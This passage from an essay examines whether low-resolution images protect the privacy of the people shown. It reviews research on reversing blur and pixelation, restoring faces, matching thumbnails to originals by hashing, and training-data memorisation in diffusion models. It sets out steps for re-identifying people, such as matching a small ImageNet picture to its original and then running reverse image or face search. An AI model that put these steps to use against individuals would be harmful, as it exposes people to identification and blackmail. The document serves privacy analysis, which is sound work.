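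1. Start with a picture of random noise.
2. Blur it with the same program that blurred the target.
3. Measure how far the result is from the target.
4. Work out, for each pixel of the unblurred guess, whether making it brighter or darker would reduce that distance, and adjust all the pixels slightly.
5. Repeat from step 2, for example 5,000 times.

Ordinary software makes step 4 harder. PIL, a widely used image library, approximates Gaussian blur with three passes along the rows and three along the columns, and rounds the pixel values after each pass. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the blurred image doesn't show which way to adjust that pixel. Mahloujifar and colleagues rewrote the blur so that step 4 ignores the rounding.

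Pixelation defeats the attack because too many different images produce the same pixelated picture. The pixelated picture is itself one of them, since pixelating it again changes nothing. An attack that starts from noise shifts all the pixels in a block by the same amount until their average is right, and then makes no further changes.

The researchers measured success by testing whether software trained on clear images could read digits and number plates before and after the attack. The digits came from MNIST, a standard teaching dataset of handwritten digits, and from house numbers in Google Street View. The figures for number plates are the share of characters read correctly.

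| Content | Alteration | Correct before the attack | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Lighter blur | 47.8% | 79.8% |
| | Heavier blur | 12.9% | 58.8% |
| | 4×4 pixelation | 23.5% | 23.4% |
| Street-view digits | Lighter blur | 56.8% | 84.2% |
| | Heavier blur | 29.6% | 55.4% |
| | 4×4 pixelation | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Number plates | Lighter blur | 35% | 88% |
| | Heavier blur | 26% | 60% |
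| | 4×4 pixelation | 24.6% | 24.6% |

Here 4×4 pixelation leaves only a grid of 4×4 blocks, which for number plates covers the whole plate. The 24.6% is barely above the 22% that the plate reader scored when the whole plate was a single colour. It presumably guessed from the fixed format of the plates it was trained on.

Like McPherson and colleagues, Mahloujifar and colleagues tried a discrimination attack, training a classifier on labelled digits that they had pixelated in the same way. It correctly identified 83.5% of the handwritten MNIST digits at 4×4, compared with 23.4% after the reversal attack. A picture that nobody can restore may therefore still be readable. The classifier did worse on street-view digits, identifying 55.1% at 4×4 and 23.8% at 2×2. The researchers suspect this is because the MNIST images are so clean that their digits are easy to tell apart.

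They call the discrimination attack less realistic than the reversal attack because the attacker needs such labelled examples. With downsampled ImageNet, anyone with labelled photographs can make them, because the method used to shrink the images is public.

Their pixelation tests used grids no finer than 4×4, which is about the detail left in a background face in a 32×32 image. The face in a close portrait can be nearly 40 pixels wide in a 64×64 image. Other researchers' software read 89% of street-view digits at 8×8, so the protection weakens quickly as the grid gets finer.

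Mahloujifar and colleagues also showed some faces that their attack had restored from blur, but they did not measure whether anyone could recognise them, because trying to identify real people would have raised ethical concerns. The attack also uses no knowledge of what a face or a digit looks like, so it does not favour a face over static. Its failure against pixelation is therefore little evidence of whether an attacker who rules out implausible pictures would fail too.

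### How distinguishable two people remain

*Privacy Blur* also has a mathematical analysis that does apply to faces. It treats each person as a source of pictures, namely all the photographs that someone might take of that face, some more likely than others. Two people are hard to tell apart if their pictures overlap a lot. The researchers measure the difference with the Rényi divergence:

D = log( Σ p(x)^α · q(x)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1)

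p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of picture x for the first and second person, and the sum runs over all possible pictures. α is a number above 1 that sets how much weight the divergence gives to pictures that are much more likely for the first person than for the second. The divergence is zero if each picture has the same probability for both people, and infinite if they never produce the same picture.

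Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that exact Gaussian blur leaves the divergence unchanged and that covering the face with a black box reduces it to zero. Pixelation can reduce it or leave it unchanged.

This result gives no guarantee for any particular pair of people, because it does not establish how large the reduction is. Suppose wrinkles always give four pixels on one man's cheek the values 255, 125, 255 and 125, while the same pixels on another man's smooth cheek are always 190. Averaging makes the two patches identical. If the second man instead has a dark beard and his pixels are always 60, the averages are 190 and 60, and the men are as easy to tell apart as before. Mahloujifar and colleagues accept that no guarantee can hold for every set of people. Some faces differ mainly in fine detail, while others differ in hairline or skin tone.

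A general rule in information theory is that processing data cannot add information about its source. A face restored from one small picture and general knowledge of faces therefore cannot contain more evidence about who the person is than the small picture did. However, it can present that evidence in a form that ordinary face recognition software handles better.

### Filling gaps from what faces have in common

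In *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024) tested 15 methods of anonymising faces against an attacker who has learned about faces. They found that 11, including pixelation, were at least partly reversible, meaning that face recognition software identified people more often after the attack than before it, though not necessarily as often as in clear photographs.

Todt and colleagues assume an attacker who can run the method that alters the faces but does not need to know how it works. The attacker applies the method to a collection of clear faces and trains a neural network to turn each altered face back into the original. Todt and colleagues trained the network on photographs of 4,500 celebrities and tested it on altered pictures of 300 others. They then used several face recognisers to compare the restored pictures with clear photographs of those 300 people.

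An obscured image can be restored by inversion or reconstruction. Inversion directly undoes the method used to obscure the image. It works almost perfectly if the method only shuffled blocks of the picture, since all the pixels are still there. Reconstruction fills in missing parts using regularities that a network has learned. For example, both eyes usually have the same colour and sit at a predictable height in the face, so the network can draw an eye from a smudge in the right place.

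Todt and colleagues pixelated faces of 224×224 pixels into a 16×16 grid of blocks, each the average of 196 pixels. The network did better on these faces when it had a layer that connected distant parts of the picture. This makes sense if one part of a face helps to fill in another.

Pixelation removes information, because each block replaces 196 pixels with their average. Todt and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that it is reversible because it obscures identifying information without removing it. A better explanation is that the 16×16 grid of blocks still held enough evidence of identity, and the network converted it into the kind of picture that recognition systems are designed for. Details the network took from faces in general could make the result look natural, but could not reveal a mole or scar that had left no trace in the blocks.

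Filling in missing detail can even make faces harder to recognise. When a black bar covered the eyes, recognition software did better comparing the altered pictures with one another than using restored ones. The same happened with some methods that replace most of the face. Todt and colleagues conclude that wrong information can harm recognition more than missing information.

The test favoured the attacker in some ways, because the faces were large and clear and each person was one of only 300 candidates. But the attack also worked against most methods of altering the pictures when the researchers trained the network on computer-generated faces, so an attacker may not need a collection of real ones. The attacker does need to know roughly how the pictures were altered, because a network trained on one kind of alteration did much worse on another. With downsampled ImageNet, the attacker would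 already know this.

In *HYDRO*, Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026) still write that simple methods such as pixelation typically give strong privacy protection, but they say this in passing while introducing a face-replacement method. Todt and colleagues tested the claim, and it is unsafe to rely on when faces are pixelated to 16×16 blocks.

### Why a restored face can look right and be wrong

Super-resolution software enlarges a picture and adds detail. Developers usually train it on shrunken copies of clear photographs, to minimise the squared difference between each restored pixel and the original. This favours an average of the possible originals over any one of them. Suppose that half the patches that shrink to a pixel value of 190 are striped 255, 125, 255, 125, and the other half are striped 125, 255, 125, 255. If the network outputs either striped pattern, every pixel is wrong by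 130 half the time, an average squared error of 8,450. If it outputs a flat 190, every pixel is always wrong by 65, but the squared error is only 4,225. The network therefore learns to output the flat patch, and the picture stays blurry.

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) produces sharp faces by searching for any realistic face that would shrink to the given small picture. It uses StyleGAN, a network that turns lists of random numbers into photorealistic faces. PULSE starts with a random list, generates a face, shrinks it, compares it with the small picture and adjusts the numbers. After 100 such steps, which take about five seconds, it can turn a 16×16 picture into a 1,024×1,024 face. This resembles the reversal attack in *Privacy Blur*, except that PULSE searches only among pictures that look like faces, which rules out the static.

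PULSE's faces looked convincing to the forty people who rated images on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged 3.60, close to the 3.74 for real photographs. But they differed more from the true photographs, pixel by pixel, than simple smooth enlargements of the same small pictures did. Starting from different random numbers also produced visibly different faces, which all shrank to practically the same small picture.

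The choice among those people depends partly on the faces StyleGAN learned from. Menon and colleagues noticed a bias when they used PULSE on a wider range of faces. They cite a study in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white. A restored face can therefore have the wrong apparent race because the generator produces some kinds of faces more readily than others.

Menon and colleagues state that PULSE's faces are imaginary and do not help to identify anyone. They also say it demonstrates that "face recognition is not possible from low resolution or blurry images", which does not follow. PULSE shows that several invented faces can fit the same small picture, but an investigator wants to know which of the real candidates fits it, and most real people's photographs would shrink to something clearly different. The claim is also false, because some recognisers judge more than 90% of pairs of faces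 correctly at 16×16 pixels.

A plausible reconstruction is even less likely to be correct for a document than for a face. Faces have many regularities, but the digits of a card number are mostly independent of one another, so software that sharpens an unreadable card has little information from which to infer them. It may produce clear digits that match no real card, or that match someone else's.

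### Whether restored faces match the right person

*Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a restored face can be matched to the right person. The researchers shrank photographs of 500 celebrities from 128×128 pixels to 16×16 and restored them with several published methods and their own, FASR++. They then searched for each person in a gallery with one clear photograph of everyone. They repeated the test with 90 people from a surveillance dataset, again after shrinking the pictures.

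| Restoration method | Right person ranked first: 500 celebrities | Right person ranked first: 90 people in surveillance images |
|---|---|---|
| None, only enlarged | 11.8% | 31.1% |
| GFPGAN | 19.8% | 17.8% |
| SPARNET | 21.8% | 32.7% |
| SR3 | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| SDE-SR | 45.6% | 47.1% |
| FASR++, with extra pictures of the person | 59.6% | 52.2% |

A random guess would be right 0.2% of the time for the celebrities and 1.1% for the surveillance images. SDE-SR almost quadrupled the share of celebrities that the recognition software identified correctly, using only the 16×16 picture and what it had learned about other faces. The extra matches must come from evidence already in the small pictures. The recognition software had learned from photographs collected on the web, and it could make little use of that evidence until SDE-SR had redrawn the face. McPherson and colleagues recognised faces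 without this step by training a network directly on pixelated images.

FASR++ does better than the other methods partly because it combines the small picture with other low-resolution pictures of the same person. It uses more than eight of these for each celebrity and five for each person in the surveillance test. A video camera could realistically supply such a series, but ImageNet doesn't have one for someone who appears in it only once.

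The GFPGAN results show the risk of judging restoration by eye. On a standard measure of visual similarity, its restored surveillance faces were closer to the true photographs than the unrestored images were, yet correct matches fell from 31.1% to 17.8%. *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification* (2026) compares restorations of surveillance faces of about 32×32 pixels. It reports that VQFR gave the finest detail of the existing methods but ignored the person's identity and gender. The paper promotes a rival method and bases this assessment on visual inspection, so it is weaker evidence than the measurements by dos Santos and colleagues, though consistent with them.

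### Restoring a face from other photographs

Other photographs of the person can supply detail that the small picture lacks. Du, Wang and Chan (2026), in *AlbumVSR*, used a personal photo album to help restore heavily degraded video of faces. The album raised the average similarity to the true face from 0.586 to 0.670, as scored by a face recogniser on a scale where 1 means identical. The method in *IConFace* (2026), which also uses reference photographs, preserved 160 of 167 personal traits, such as moles, that human checkers had confirmed in both the true picture and a reference photograph.

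Such tools are useful for repairing a family video, where everyone knows who is in it. They are much less useful for identifying an unknown person, because the user has to choose the album first. If an investigator supplies photographs of the wrong suspect, the software may well give the blurred face that suspect's features, and the result would look like confirmation even though the resemblance came from the album.

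Restored faces also produce many false matches. Even with FASR++, the top match was the wrong person for about 40% of the celebrities, and with SDE-SR it was wrong for more than half. Each wrong match pointed to a real person. The survey *Face De-Identification* says a protected face should not be traceable to its owner or match anyone else. By that standard, low resolution also fails to protect privacy when a small face yields a confident match to a stranger.

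Other wrongful arrests besides the one in Detroit have been linked to facial recognition. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen in recent years. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes an innocent 38-year-old who lost $45,000 and was separated from his daughter by a court order. Payne attributes such arrests to poor investigation as well as faulty use of the software.

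A restored face could make careless investigation more likely because it hides how little evidence there is. A 16×16 face is visibly vague, but the restored version looks like an ordinary photograph. Anyone who shows a restored face should also show the small original and several different restorations that fit it equally well.

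## What small images still reveal, and how they lead back to the originals

Someone who can neither recognise nor restore a small face may still learn a lot from the rest of the picture, or find the original full-size photograph. Premise 4 rules this out, since it states that nothing else in the small image or its accompanying record leads back to the person.

### What remains without a readable face

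Averaging destroys fine detail but preserves broad areas of colour. A red jacket that takes up a fifth of a photograph's height is about six pixels high at 32×32, and those pixels are still red. Bare skin, sand and a white wedding dress survive in the same way. Skin colour survives too, although the lighting can mislead a viewer about it. Studies have found that people can reliably judge gender and emotion from a face of 16×16 pixels.

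Torralba, Fergus and Freeman planned to store tens of millions of web pictures at 32×32 pixels, so in *80 million tiny images* they measured how much people can make out in pictures that small. Six participants sorted colour pictures into 15 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, coast and street. At 32×32 they were right more than 80% of the time, only about 7% below their score at 256×256. Accuracy fell quickly at smaller sizes. In another test, four people looked for cars in photographs shrunk to 32 pixels on the shorter side and missed only about 10% of the cars.

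Context explains much of this success. Participants also outlined and named the objects in 32×32 pictures and got more than 80% of them right, including some that nobody could identify when cut out of the scene. A few brown pixels beside a table are probably a chair, and a smudge behind a steering wheel is probably a driver.

Software can use these cues too. For each picture, Torralba and colleagues found the 80 most similar ones in their collection, comparing pixels while allowing for small shifts. They then used the words attached to those 80 as votes on whether the picture showed a person. The closest matches often showed people in similar poses and clothing, with the body in the same part of the frame. On 1,018 search results for the word "person", the method worked about as well on 32×32 copies as a standard face detector did on the full-size pictures. The face detector did far worse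 on the small copies, so a researcher who runs one on small images and finds nothing can't conclude that they show no people.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from engineers who proposed low resolution as a safeguard, because their cameras still have to perform a task. The ceiling cameras in *How low can you go?* were meant to count people in meeting rooms without identifying them. In rooms used for training, the detector performed acceptably even at 96×96 pixels, the smallest size the network could take, but in an unfamiliar room only the 448×448 version did well enough. The researchers suggest recording sharp footage for the first few hours in each new room and retraining the detector on it, so the first people to use the room would not be protected by low resolution.

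*Privacy-Preserving Human Activity Recognition from Extreme Low Resolution* used much smaller images, of 16×12 pixels. Its method makes many small copies of each sharp training video, each slightly shifted, rotated or rescaled. This helps because a tiny camera movement changes which parts of the scene fall into each pixel. The researchers compared their results with the best published results for larger video.

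| Videos | Best accuracy at 320×240 | Best accuracy at 16×12 |
|---|---|---|
| People interacting with a robot, filmed by the robot | 96.7% | 96.4% |
| Activities filmed by a camera on a dog's back | 73.0% | 67.4% |
| 51 kinds of action, mostly in film clips | 57.2% | 28.7% |

For the robot, 192 pixels were practically as good as 76,800. Accuracy on the film clips fell by half but stayed well above the 2% expected from random guessing. Video also contains movement, which a single ImageNet picture lacks, so these figures overstate what software could learn from a still. However, on the film clips at 16×12, software that used only the outlines in each frame was more accurate (20.8%) than software that used only movement (14.7%).

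Nudity can also remain recognizable in small images. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set due to racist* reports that the collection Torralba and colleagues built, in which every image was 32×32 pixels, contained pornographic pictures and photographs taken up women's skirts. The category names probably helped the auditors find these images, but their content was still visible at that size.

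Most of these details don't identify anyone by themselves, but they can in combination, or for someone who already knows part of the story. Suppose one man in 20 wears trunks of a certain colour, one in five has a certain build, and one in 100 was on a certain beach that summer. If these facts are independent, all three apply to one man in 10,000. That would leave about 100 candidates in a city with a million men, but probably only one among Ben's colleagues. Because people change their clothes, clothing is most useful for linking pictures from the same day.

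Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues similarly say in *PASS* that photographs with blurred faces are still personal data under the GDPR if context makes the person recognisable, but they do not measure how often that happens. There is therefore good evidence that small images reveal what people are doing and roughly what they look like, but much less evidence about how often this is enough to name a stranger. Using a small image to find the original photograph is usually a more serious threat.

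### How a perceptual hash matches a thumbnail to its original

Child-protection services and social networks use perceptual hashes, like PhotoDNA's, to recognise a known picture after someone has resized or recompressed it. A common one, pHash, works as follows:

1. Discard the colour and shrink the picture to 32×32 pixels.
2. Describe the result as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to fine ripples.
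3. Keep the strengths of 64 of the broadest patterns and ignore the rest.
4. Find the median of those strengths. Write 1 for each pattern above it and 0 for each of the others.

Software compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their codes differ, which is called the Hamming distance. Suppose there were only four patterns, with strengths of 90, 40, 10 and −20. The median is 25, so the code is 1100. A thumbnail of the same picture might give 88, 41, 12 and −19, with a median of 26.5. Its code is also 1100, so the Hamming distance is 0. The 64-bit codes of two unrelated pictures match at about half their positions by chance, so their distance is about 32.

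Shrinking an image does little to defeat this method, because the method's first step is to shrink the image, which discards the same fine detail.

McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared the hashes of 250,000 Flickr photographs with those of 96×96-pixel thumbnails that Windows had made from them. The next table converts the average distances between the hashes into numbers of bits. PDQ comes from Facebook and NeuralHash from Apple.

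| Hash | Length in bits | Bits that differ: thumbnail and original | Bits that differ: unrelated pictures | Thumbnails with exactly the same hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 64 | 1.6 | 31 | 39.1% |
| Blockhash | 256 | 6.5 | 126 | 5.6% |
| NeuralHash | 96 | 7.8 | 48 | 1.0% |
| PDQ | 256 | 18 | 128 | 0.006% |

Exact matches are rare for most of these hashes, but a search can succeed without them. With PDQ, the distance between unrelated pictures has a standard deviation of only about 8 bits, so a typical thumbnail is far closer to its original than unrelated pictures are to each other. Still, every hash failed badly on a few pictures. McKeown and Buchanan mention an earlier study of Windows thumbnails in which neither pHash nor Blockhash was reliable enough for forensic work on its own.

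Cropping and mirroring make a picture much harder to match to its original than shrinking does. Cutting 5% off each edge raised the average PDQ distance to 83 bits, and mirroring made a picture's hash look unrelated to the original's. Cropping pictures before shrinking them therefore gives a dataset some protection, unless the person searching knows how they were cropped.

The 96×96 thumbnails are larger than most downsampled ImageNet pictures. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested thumbnails as small as 32 pixels on the longer side, using 225,887 images from Australian police investigations into child abuse. They counted a thumbnail as a match if its PDQ hash differed from the original's in at most 30 of the 256 bits. Nearly all thumbnails matched at 256 pixels. Most matched at 128 and 64, though many failed at 64, and PDQ worked poorly at 32.

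This only partly supports the use of 32×32 images as a safeguard. The limit of 30 bits is strict because police and social networks need few false alarms. A picture 60 bits from its original would fail the test, even though it would be about eight standard deviations closer than the average unrelated picture. Someone willing to look through a list of the nearest candidates can accept much weaker matches.

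*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tried to match altered images to their originals in a set of 98,985. A 256-bit code computed with a neural network ranked the right original first for 83.2% of the altered copies, but it detected 51.9% of the copies when the match threshold allowed one false match per ten million pairs. The alterations included crops and rotations, so the figures don't measure resizing alone.

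Searching a larger collection also produces more false matches. At one false match per ten million pairs, a search of those 98,985 images would return a wrong match about once in 100 searches, while a search of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion images would return nearly 600 wrong matches per search. Large companies still do this kind of matching routinely. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (2021) describes how Facebook computes several such codes for images as people upload them.

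### From a small picture to a name

The original can often be found without a hash. A small file that keeps its ImageNet file name can be looked up in the full-size dataset, and each row of LAION-5B contains the image's web address. Even without a name or an address, someone with full-size ImageNet can shrink its pictures by the published method and find the one that gives the same result. This comparison uses all 3,072 numbers in a 32×32 colour picture instead of a hash, so PDQ's weakness at 32 pixels doesn't affect it. The right photograph should match exactly, or very nearly if the software differs slightly.

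Full-size ImageNet-1k remains easy to get, so anyone who has a picture from downsampled ImageNet can almost certainly find its original. Matching compares the whole picture, so it is just as easy when the face in the small copy is two pixels wide as when it is 20.

The rest of the search uses the full-resolution original. A reverse image search can find other copies of the photograph, and one may be on a page with a caption. Some services search by face instead and can find different photographs of the same person. Either kind of search can lead to a name, a workplace or a social media account.

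Prabhu and Birhane found these later steps easy when they identified women in ImageNet's intimate photographs. The people they identified included teachers, medical professionals and professors. Prabhu and Birhane warn that someone could use the same services for blackmail, and that exposure would be especially dangerous for sex workers in places that punish or condemn their work. Women face a greater risk because the categories with the most sexual images contain more women than men.

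Prabhu and Birhane don't report how many people they searched for, so their success rate is unknown. They also started from full-size photographs, which skips the step of matching a small copy to its full-size ImageNet original, but that step is the easiest. The later steps are less certain, because a person may be facing away from the camera or have no other photographs online, and the page with the caption may have disappeared.

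Some face search services let people ask to have a picture removed from their index. Prabhu and Birhane suggest that auditors list the identifiable people they find in a dataset and guide them through such requests. This would make those people harder to find even while old copies of the dataset remain in use.

### Deleting the originals and the identifiers

A researcher can delete the full-size photographs, file names, captions and web addresses after shrinking the pictures. For ImageNet, this makes an accidental leak less harmful but does little to stop someone determined to find the originals, because thousands of other people have copies.

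It helps more with pictures that the researcher scraped from the web. Someone who obtains the small files then has to search the web for each original, using a poor-quality query that may return many false matches. If the original is no longer online and nobody kept a copy, the search will fail, and the remaining risk comes from what the small picture shows. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for a private collection of photographs that have since vanished from the web, and least plausible for ImageNet.

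Deleting the originals also makes the collection harder to check for abuse images. Child-protection organisations share hashes of known abuse images because sharing the images themselves would be illegal. An auditor who has only hashes of the full-size images cannot shrink those images and compare them pixel by pixel with the collection, and comparing hashes works poorly at 32 pixels. Someone trying to identify a person from ImageNet has the originals and can shrink them for comparison. Low resolution can therefore hinder the auditor more than it hinders someone trying to identify a person.

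The remedy is to check the photographs at full size, with the help of an authorised service, before shrinking them. A researcher can also keep the web addresses in a separate file that few people can open, and use it to find and remove a picture later. That file leads straight back to the people shown, so it needs as much protection as the originals.

### 80 Million Tiny Images

The collection that Torralba and colleagues published in 2008 is the best test of these ideas because it never had a full-size version. They searched for 75,062 nouns from WordNet on seven image search engines over eight months. This produced 97 million pictures, of which 79,302,017 remained after they removed blank images and duplicates among the results for each word. They could not store so many at full size, so their software shrank each picture to 32×32 pixels as it arrived. They estimated that 23% of the pictures,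 or about 18 million, showed people.

This method avoids storing a collection of sharp photographs, but the team kept the identifiers. *Tiny Images Dataset*, by Fergus, Torralba and Freeman, describes a file of automatically recorded information about all 79 million pictures, including the file name, the search engine and the web address of a thumbnail. The file takes up 57 gigabytes, a quarter as much as the pictures. Premise 4 was therefore false for this dataset from the start, though many of the addresses have presumably stopped working.

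Each picture was also labelled with the noun used to search for it. Nobody had checked most of these labels, and in a sample that the team examined by hand, only about 44% of the lower-ranked search results matched the word. VentureBeat reports that nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with a racial slur, and that other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". A person could get such a label merely because a search engine had returned their picture. Anyone who then identified that person would find a damaging and possibly baseless accusation attached to the photograph, because shrinking a picture does not remove its label.

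The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic* (2020) reproduces the statement the creators issued when they withdrew the dataset. They apologise for derogatory category names and offensive images, and attribute both to automated collection based on WordNet's nouns. In a passage that VentureBeat quotes, they add that such material "alienates an important part of our community" and contributes to harmful biases in AI systems.

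They doubted that people could find every offensive image among so many small pictures, so they took the whole dataset offline permanently instead of deleting only the offensive categories. They also asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Their stated reasons were offence and bias, not the privacy of the people shown.

### How small images hinder audits and removal requests

The creators' statement can be reconciled with their own experiments, in which people understood 32×32 pictures well. Choosing between 15 kinds of scene is much easier than noticing offensive content in a picture that could show anything. An audit also needs a far higher success rate. If reviewers missed one offensive picture in ten, as the participants did with cars, a collection containing 100,000 such pictures would still have 10,000 after the review.

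Reviewers could not have been sure what they were looking at, and this was a bigger obstacle than the number of pictures. At one second per picture, one person would need about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work, to look through the whole collection, but a team of 20 could do it in about seven months.

The slurs were easier to find than the intimate pictures because anyone could read the list of category names, and a harmless noun gave no sign of an intimate picture filed under it. Low resolution thus made the dataset's worst pictures harder to remove, while some of them remained harmful.

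Someone who wanted to be removed from the collection faced a similar problem. Nobody can look through 79 million pictures for their own face, and ordinary face recognition works poorly on images this small. Like Ben, they would have done best to send the original photograph, or else its web address. Keeping a record of addresses therefore makes removal easier, but it also makes the people in the pictures easier to find.

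CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the subsets that remain in use, have their own labels, so they did not inherit the slurs. Each also has only 60,000 pictures, few enough to check by hand.

PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*, part of a library for testing how models handle unfamiliar inputs, can still load the full collection, though it includes a warning that the creators discourage this. It also offers a "cleaned" selection of 300,000 pictures, but the creators' doubts about checking such small images are still relevant there.

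The same code uses a list of the positions of CIFAR pictures in the larger collection, so that researchers can leave them out of an experiment. The CIFAR files don't contain web addresses, but the record for the larger collection does. Someone with an old copy of that record could therefore trace a picture of a child in CIFAR-100 to the address of a thumbnail.

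## What models trained on small images retain

A researcher who never shares the small pictures may still publish a network trained on them. The network can reveal no information beyond what the pictures contain (premise 5), but if it has memorised some of them, it can still expose them.

### What a network can hold about the originals

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing helps in guessing another. Its symbol is I(A; B), and it is zero if knowing B is no help in guessing A. Let X be the full-size photographs, Y the small copies and M the finished model. If the training software uses only Y, the photographs can affect the model only through the copies. The data processing inequality, the rule that also limits face restoration, then states:

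I(X; M) ≤ I(X; Y)

In plain words, the model holds no more information about the originals than the small copies do.

However, Y has to include everything the training software uses. If the software also uses the caption "Ben, burnt again", the model may learn a name that isn't in the image. The limit also fails if the researcher starts from a network already trained on the full-size photographs, or uses a second network, trained on larger pictures, to enlarge the first one's output.

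The inequality does not limit how much of the small pictures themselves the model retains. The 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 take up about 154 megabytes uncompressed. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) tested an image generator with 219 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At four bytes each, the parameters take up 876 megabytes, more than five times the size of the dataset. Shrinking pictures from 224×224 to 32×32 makes a dataset 49 times smaller, so a given network could more easily store all of it.

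### Extraction and membership inference

One of the two main ways researchers test for memorisation is extraction, which means getting a training picture out of a model without already having that picture. Extraction succeeds if the result is nearly identical to a picture in the training set.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a picture and wants to know whether the model trained on it. Models usually make smaller errors on pictures they have trained on, so the simplest method is to check whether the error falls below a threshold. A stronger method trains many similar models, some with the picture and some without, and checks which group's errors on it are closer to the target model's. If the target model trained on small pictures, the attacker first shrinks the picture to match.

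Learning that a picture was in the training set is usually a milder breach than recovering the picture, but it can be serious if the dataset is sensitive, for example if it contains only patients of one clinic. For ImageNet-1k it reveals almost nothing, since anyone can look up which pictures are in the dataset. Testing whether a model reveals which pictures it was trained on is still useful there, because success is a sign that the model has kept traces of individual pictures.

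### Recovering 32×32 pictures from a generator

The best-known demonstration that models retain small training images is *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), which used pictures of exactly the size that the low-resolution argument relies on. It studied diffusion models, the kind of image generator behind Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that has been added to training pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

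The researchers trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 32×32 training images. They generated 65,536 images from each model, or 1,048,576 in total, and compared each one with the training set.

Pixel-by-pixel distance alone could not identify copies, because any two pictures of a plain blue sky are close together. The researchers therefore divided the distance from a generated picture to its nearest training picture by half the average distance to the 50 nearest, and counted the generated picture as a copy only if the result was unusually small. They did not count one generated sky that was 0.06 from its nearest training picture, because it was about as close to many others. They did count a picture that was 0.07 from one training picture and more than 0.2 from almost all the rest.

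"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports recovering 1,280 different training pictures from models trained on CIFAR-10, about 2.5% of the dataset. The researchers used the training set to help recognise the copies, and they describe this experiment as a check on memorisation, not an attack. They also attacked Stable Diffusion, this time without relying on the training pictures to spot copies. They generated 500 pictures for each of 350,000 captions of heavily duplicated images and looked for captions that kept producing nearly the same picture. They found 109 near-copies of training images this way, and 58% of the images they extracted were photographs of a recognisable person.

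CIFAR-10 consists of animals and vehicles, so few of the 1,280 recovered pictures can be portraits. However, the risk seems to depend more on how unusual a picture is than on its subject. Membership inference most easily detected training pictures that looked very different from the rest of the dataset. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise links memorisation in CIFAR-10 to how few similar pictures surround a training example. Someone photographed in an odd costume or an unusual place may therefore be at greater risk than someone in a typical snapshot.

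Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained again, which reduced the number of training pictures they recovered from 1,280 to 986. They recommend removing duplicates and avoiding unnecessarily long training, but neither fully prevents models from retaining training pictures.

An attacker who has part of a picture can do better still. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and had a model fill in each one 5,000 times. The best attempts were much closer to the original when the model had trained on that picture. Someone with a cropped copy of a photograph could use such a model to recover part of what was cropped out, at the resolution of the training set.

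### Whether smaller pictures are harder to memorise

Gu and colleagues ran the most direct test of the effect of image size. They shrank CIFAR-10 pictures to 16×16 and 8×8. At each resolution, they trained the same kind of generator in the same way on training sets of different sizes. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They then estimated the largest training set for which at least 90% of the generated pictures were copies.

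| Size of picture | Numbers per picture | Largest set with 90% copies | Numbers in that whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | about 1,000 pictures | 3.1 million |
| 16×16 | 768 | just over 4,000 pictures | 3.1 million |
| 8×8 | 192 | about 8,000 pictures | 1.5 million |

Halving the width of the pictures from 32 to 16 pixels quadrupled the number that the generator could memorise in this way. The total amount of pixel data, shown in the last column, hardly changed. The network seems to have had room for a certain amount of detail, which could hold a few sharp pictures or more coarse ones. The pattern is only rough, as the total was lower at 8×8.

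In this experiment, lower resolution made each copy less detailed but allowed the generator to copy more people's pictures. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same tendency for artificial data, where a network of the same size memorised less when each example contained more numbers. Someone who trains on small pictures may also choose a smaller network, which would reduce memorisation, since narrower networks memorised fewer pictures in Gu and colleagues' tests.

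*White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) tested image sizes from 64×64 to 256×256 and found that the attack worked best at 128×128. The researchers attribute the decline at 256×256 to training time, because larger images need more training and every model got the same amount. *Membership Inference Attacks are Easier on Difficult Problems* (2021) found that attacks on networks that output images were less accurate when the attacker used fewer of the output pixels. This supports using small images, but the experiment only discarded output pixels and did not train networks on smaller images. It shows that fewer pixels give an attacker less evidence, not that the network retains less.

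A large dataset offers better protection than small pictures. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained generators on 32×32-pixel greyscale celebrity faces. The generators produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear later, after about 300 steps per training picture, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and nearly 10 million for 32,768. If the rule extended to all of ImageNet-1k, copying would begin after about 384 million steps, far more than anyone would normally run. Wider networks began copying sooner.

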